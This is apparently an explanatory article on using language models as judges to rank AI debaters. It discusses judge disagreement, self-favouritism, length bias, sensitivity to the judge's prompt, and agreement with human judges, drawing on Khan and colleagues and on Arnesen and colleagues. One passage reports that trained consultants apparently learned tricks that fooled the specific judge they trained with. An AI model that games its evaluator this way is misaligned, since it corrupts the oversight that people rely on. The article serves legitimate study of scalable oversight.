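In the final rankings, all three judges put the same three versions of GPT-4-Turbo on top and plain GPT-3.5-Turbo last. As judges, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 disagreed on the order of 11 of the 190 pairs of debaters, while GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo disagreed on 17. Most of the disagreement was in the upper middle of the rankings. The version of Claude 2.1 that submitted the best of 16 arguments came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

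Khan and colleagues think this happened because GPT-4-Turbo had also chosen which of the 16 arguments to submit, so the debater's arguments matched its preferences. A judge that helps select or train the debaters will tend to overrate them, and comparing its ratings with those of a judge that did neither can show by how much.

A judge's prompt can also change what the judge rewards. With Khan and colleagues' first prompts, judges trusted invented quotations as much as verified ones. The team tested this by relabelling one debater's verified quotations as unverified and having the judge read the debate again. The original judge's accuracy hardly changed. After the team made the instructions stricter, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were. A report should therefore give the judge's prompt as well as the judge's name.

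### Do judges favour their relatives?

Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that a model acting as judge prefers arguments written by itself or by a similar model. In the six matches between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, GPT-4-Turbo's debaters won an average of 55.2% of the verdicts when Claude was the judge and 52.7% when GPT-4-Turbo was, so if anything, each model's debaters did slightly better when the other model judged.

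GPT-3.5-Turbo looks more likely to favour its own family. In six matches against versions of Claude, its debaters won 44% of the verdicts when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and 33% when GPT-4-Turbo was. But GPT-3.5-Turbo is a weak judge that pulls all win rates towards 50%, which helps any debater that usually loses. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the gap between Claude and plain GPT-3.5-Turbo shrank from 323 points to 151. The gap between the best and worst versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo shrank by almost the same proportion, from 214 points to 102, and favouritism can't explain that because both versions belong to the judge's family.

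One match is harder to explain this way, because pulling a win rate towards 50% can't turn a loss into a win. The best version of GPT-3.5-Turbo won 42.3% against plain Claude 2.1 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but 52.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The figure was 49.7% with Claude 2.1 as the judge, so GPT-4-Turbo may have been the outlier.

The small replication on school mathematics questions found stronger evidence of favouritism. Its GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and its Llama 2 7B judge with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last among the seven debaters, while neither Llama judge did. A weak judge's tendency towards 50% wouldn't change the order of the debaters in this way. But the replication used only 100 questions and four judges, and weak judges make many random errors, so it doesn't show how large or common the effect is.

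Even a real preference might not mean that a model recognises its own writing. Similar models may make the same mistakes in mathematics, for example, and so fail to notice them in each other's arguments.

### Longer arguments

All model judges may prefer longer arguments, and comparing the judges wouldn't reveal a preference they share. When Khan and colleagues had models revise their arguments after criticism, the revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the team couldn't tell whether the changes in content or the added length had helped.

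In the six-player tournament described earlier, asking a model for more words was enough to raise its rating. Some of the gain might be deserved, because a longer argument can contain more evidence, but not when the longer argument is worse.

The target length in the main tournament was 100 words. Arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150 were rejected, and overlong ones were cut if too few acceptable arguments remained. This removed the largest differences in length, but one debater could still write twice as much as another. GPT-4-Turbo kept close to 100 words, while debaters that revised their arguments tended to write more. The limit may also favour models that are good at following length instructions, although the ranking is meant to measure debating skill.

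The alternative is to adjust the judge's preferences for answer length afterwards, as the AlpacaEval benchmark does with a statistical model. When Xu and colleagues applied that model to their round-robin, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.854 to 0.964. Length was a much bigger problem on that benchmark than circular preferences, since replacing the fixed opponent with a round-robin had added only 0.04 to the correlation without the length correction and 0.014 with it.

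A correction like this is riskier in debates. If good debaters write more because they find more evidence, it will remove credit for that skill along with the bias. A word limit avoids this because every debater has the same space. Researchers can use both by setting a narrow limit and then checking whether the longer side still wins more often when the same two debaters meet.

### Model judges and human judges

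Agreement between model judges doesn't show that people would agree with them. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges did about equally well with two debaters that model judges had rated far apart. This is only indirect evidence that people would rank debaters differently, because the human judges never saw two different models debate each other. A direct test would have people judge a sample of the tournament's matches, preferably the close ones.

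Some of the things that persuade people may also be things the model judges should reward. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. More than half found longer arguments easier to judge, so human verdicts may have a length bias too.

Arnesen and colleagues found a 0.98 correlation between two judges on debaters' win rates, the strongest published agreement on this measure. But this was an easy case. The debaters were all checkpoints of one model, so they probably wrote in similar styles, and both judges were OpenAI models. Judges would have more to disagree about if the debaters came from several companies.

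High agreement isn't automatic, since in the same experiment the correlation between the two judges was only 0.51 for consultants, which argue without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the consultants had learned tricks that worked on the judge they trained with, while debaters had learned ways of arguing that also convinced other judges. An opponent may make such tricks less effective, which is encouraging for debate rankings.

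### What researchers can do about the judge

Asking the same judge several times removes some random error. With three votes, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates rose by 4 percentage points, and further votes added nothing. But a judge that prefers long arguments will usually prefer them in every vote, so repeated voting does little to correct that bias.

A panel of different models can balance out preferences that its members don't share, such as favouring models from their own family, but not preferences they have in common. The rating gaps also depend on which judges are on the panel. In the match between Claude and plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging the three judges' win rates gives 78.6%, or a gap of 226 Elo points. Replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge with a stronger model would probably have widened the gap.

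Researchers can reduce favouritism by excluding judges from the same family as a debater, but if they do this pairing by pairing, different pairings will have different judges. One judge might turn a given difference in skill into a gap of 323 points and another into a gap of 151, so the rating gaps would not add up across pairings even if the differences in skill did. It is safer to exclude a related judge from the whole tournament. That is difficult when the pool includes models from every major company, and a fixed panel with members from several families is then the better compromise.

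The most informative option is to publish a separate rating from each judge. This takes relatively little extra work because the debates don't have to run again. Readers can then see that Khan and colleagues' top three were the same with every judge, while the order just below them depended on the judge, which a combined rating would hide. If the researchers also publish the transcripts, others can add new judges later, including human ones.
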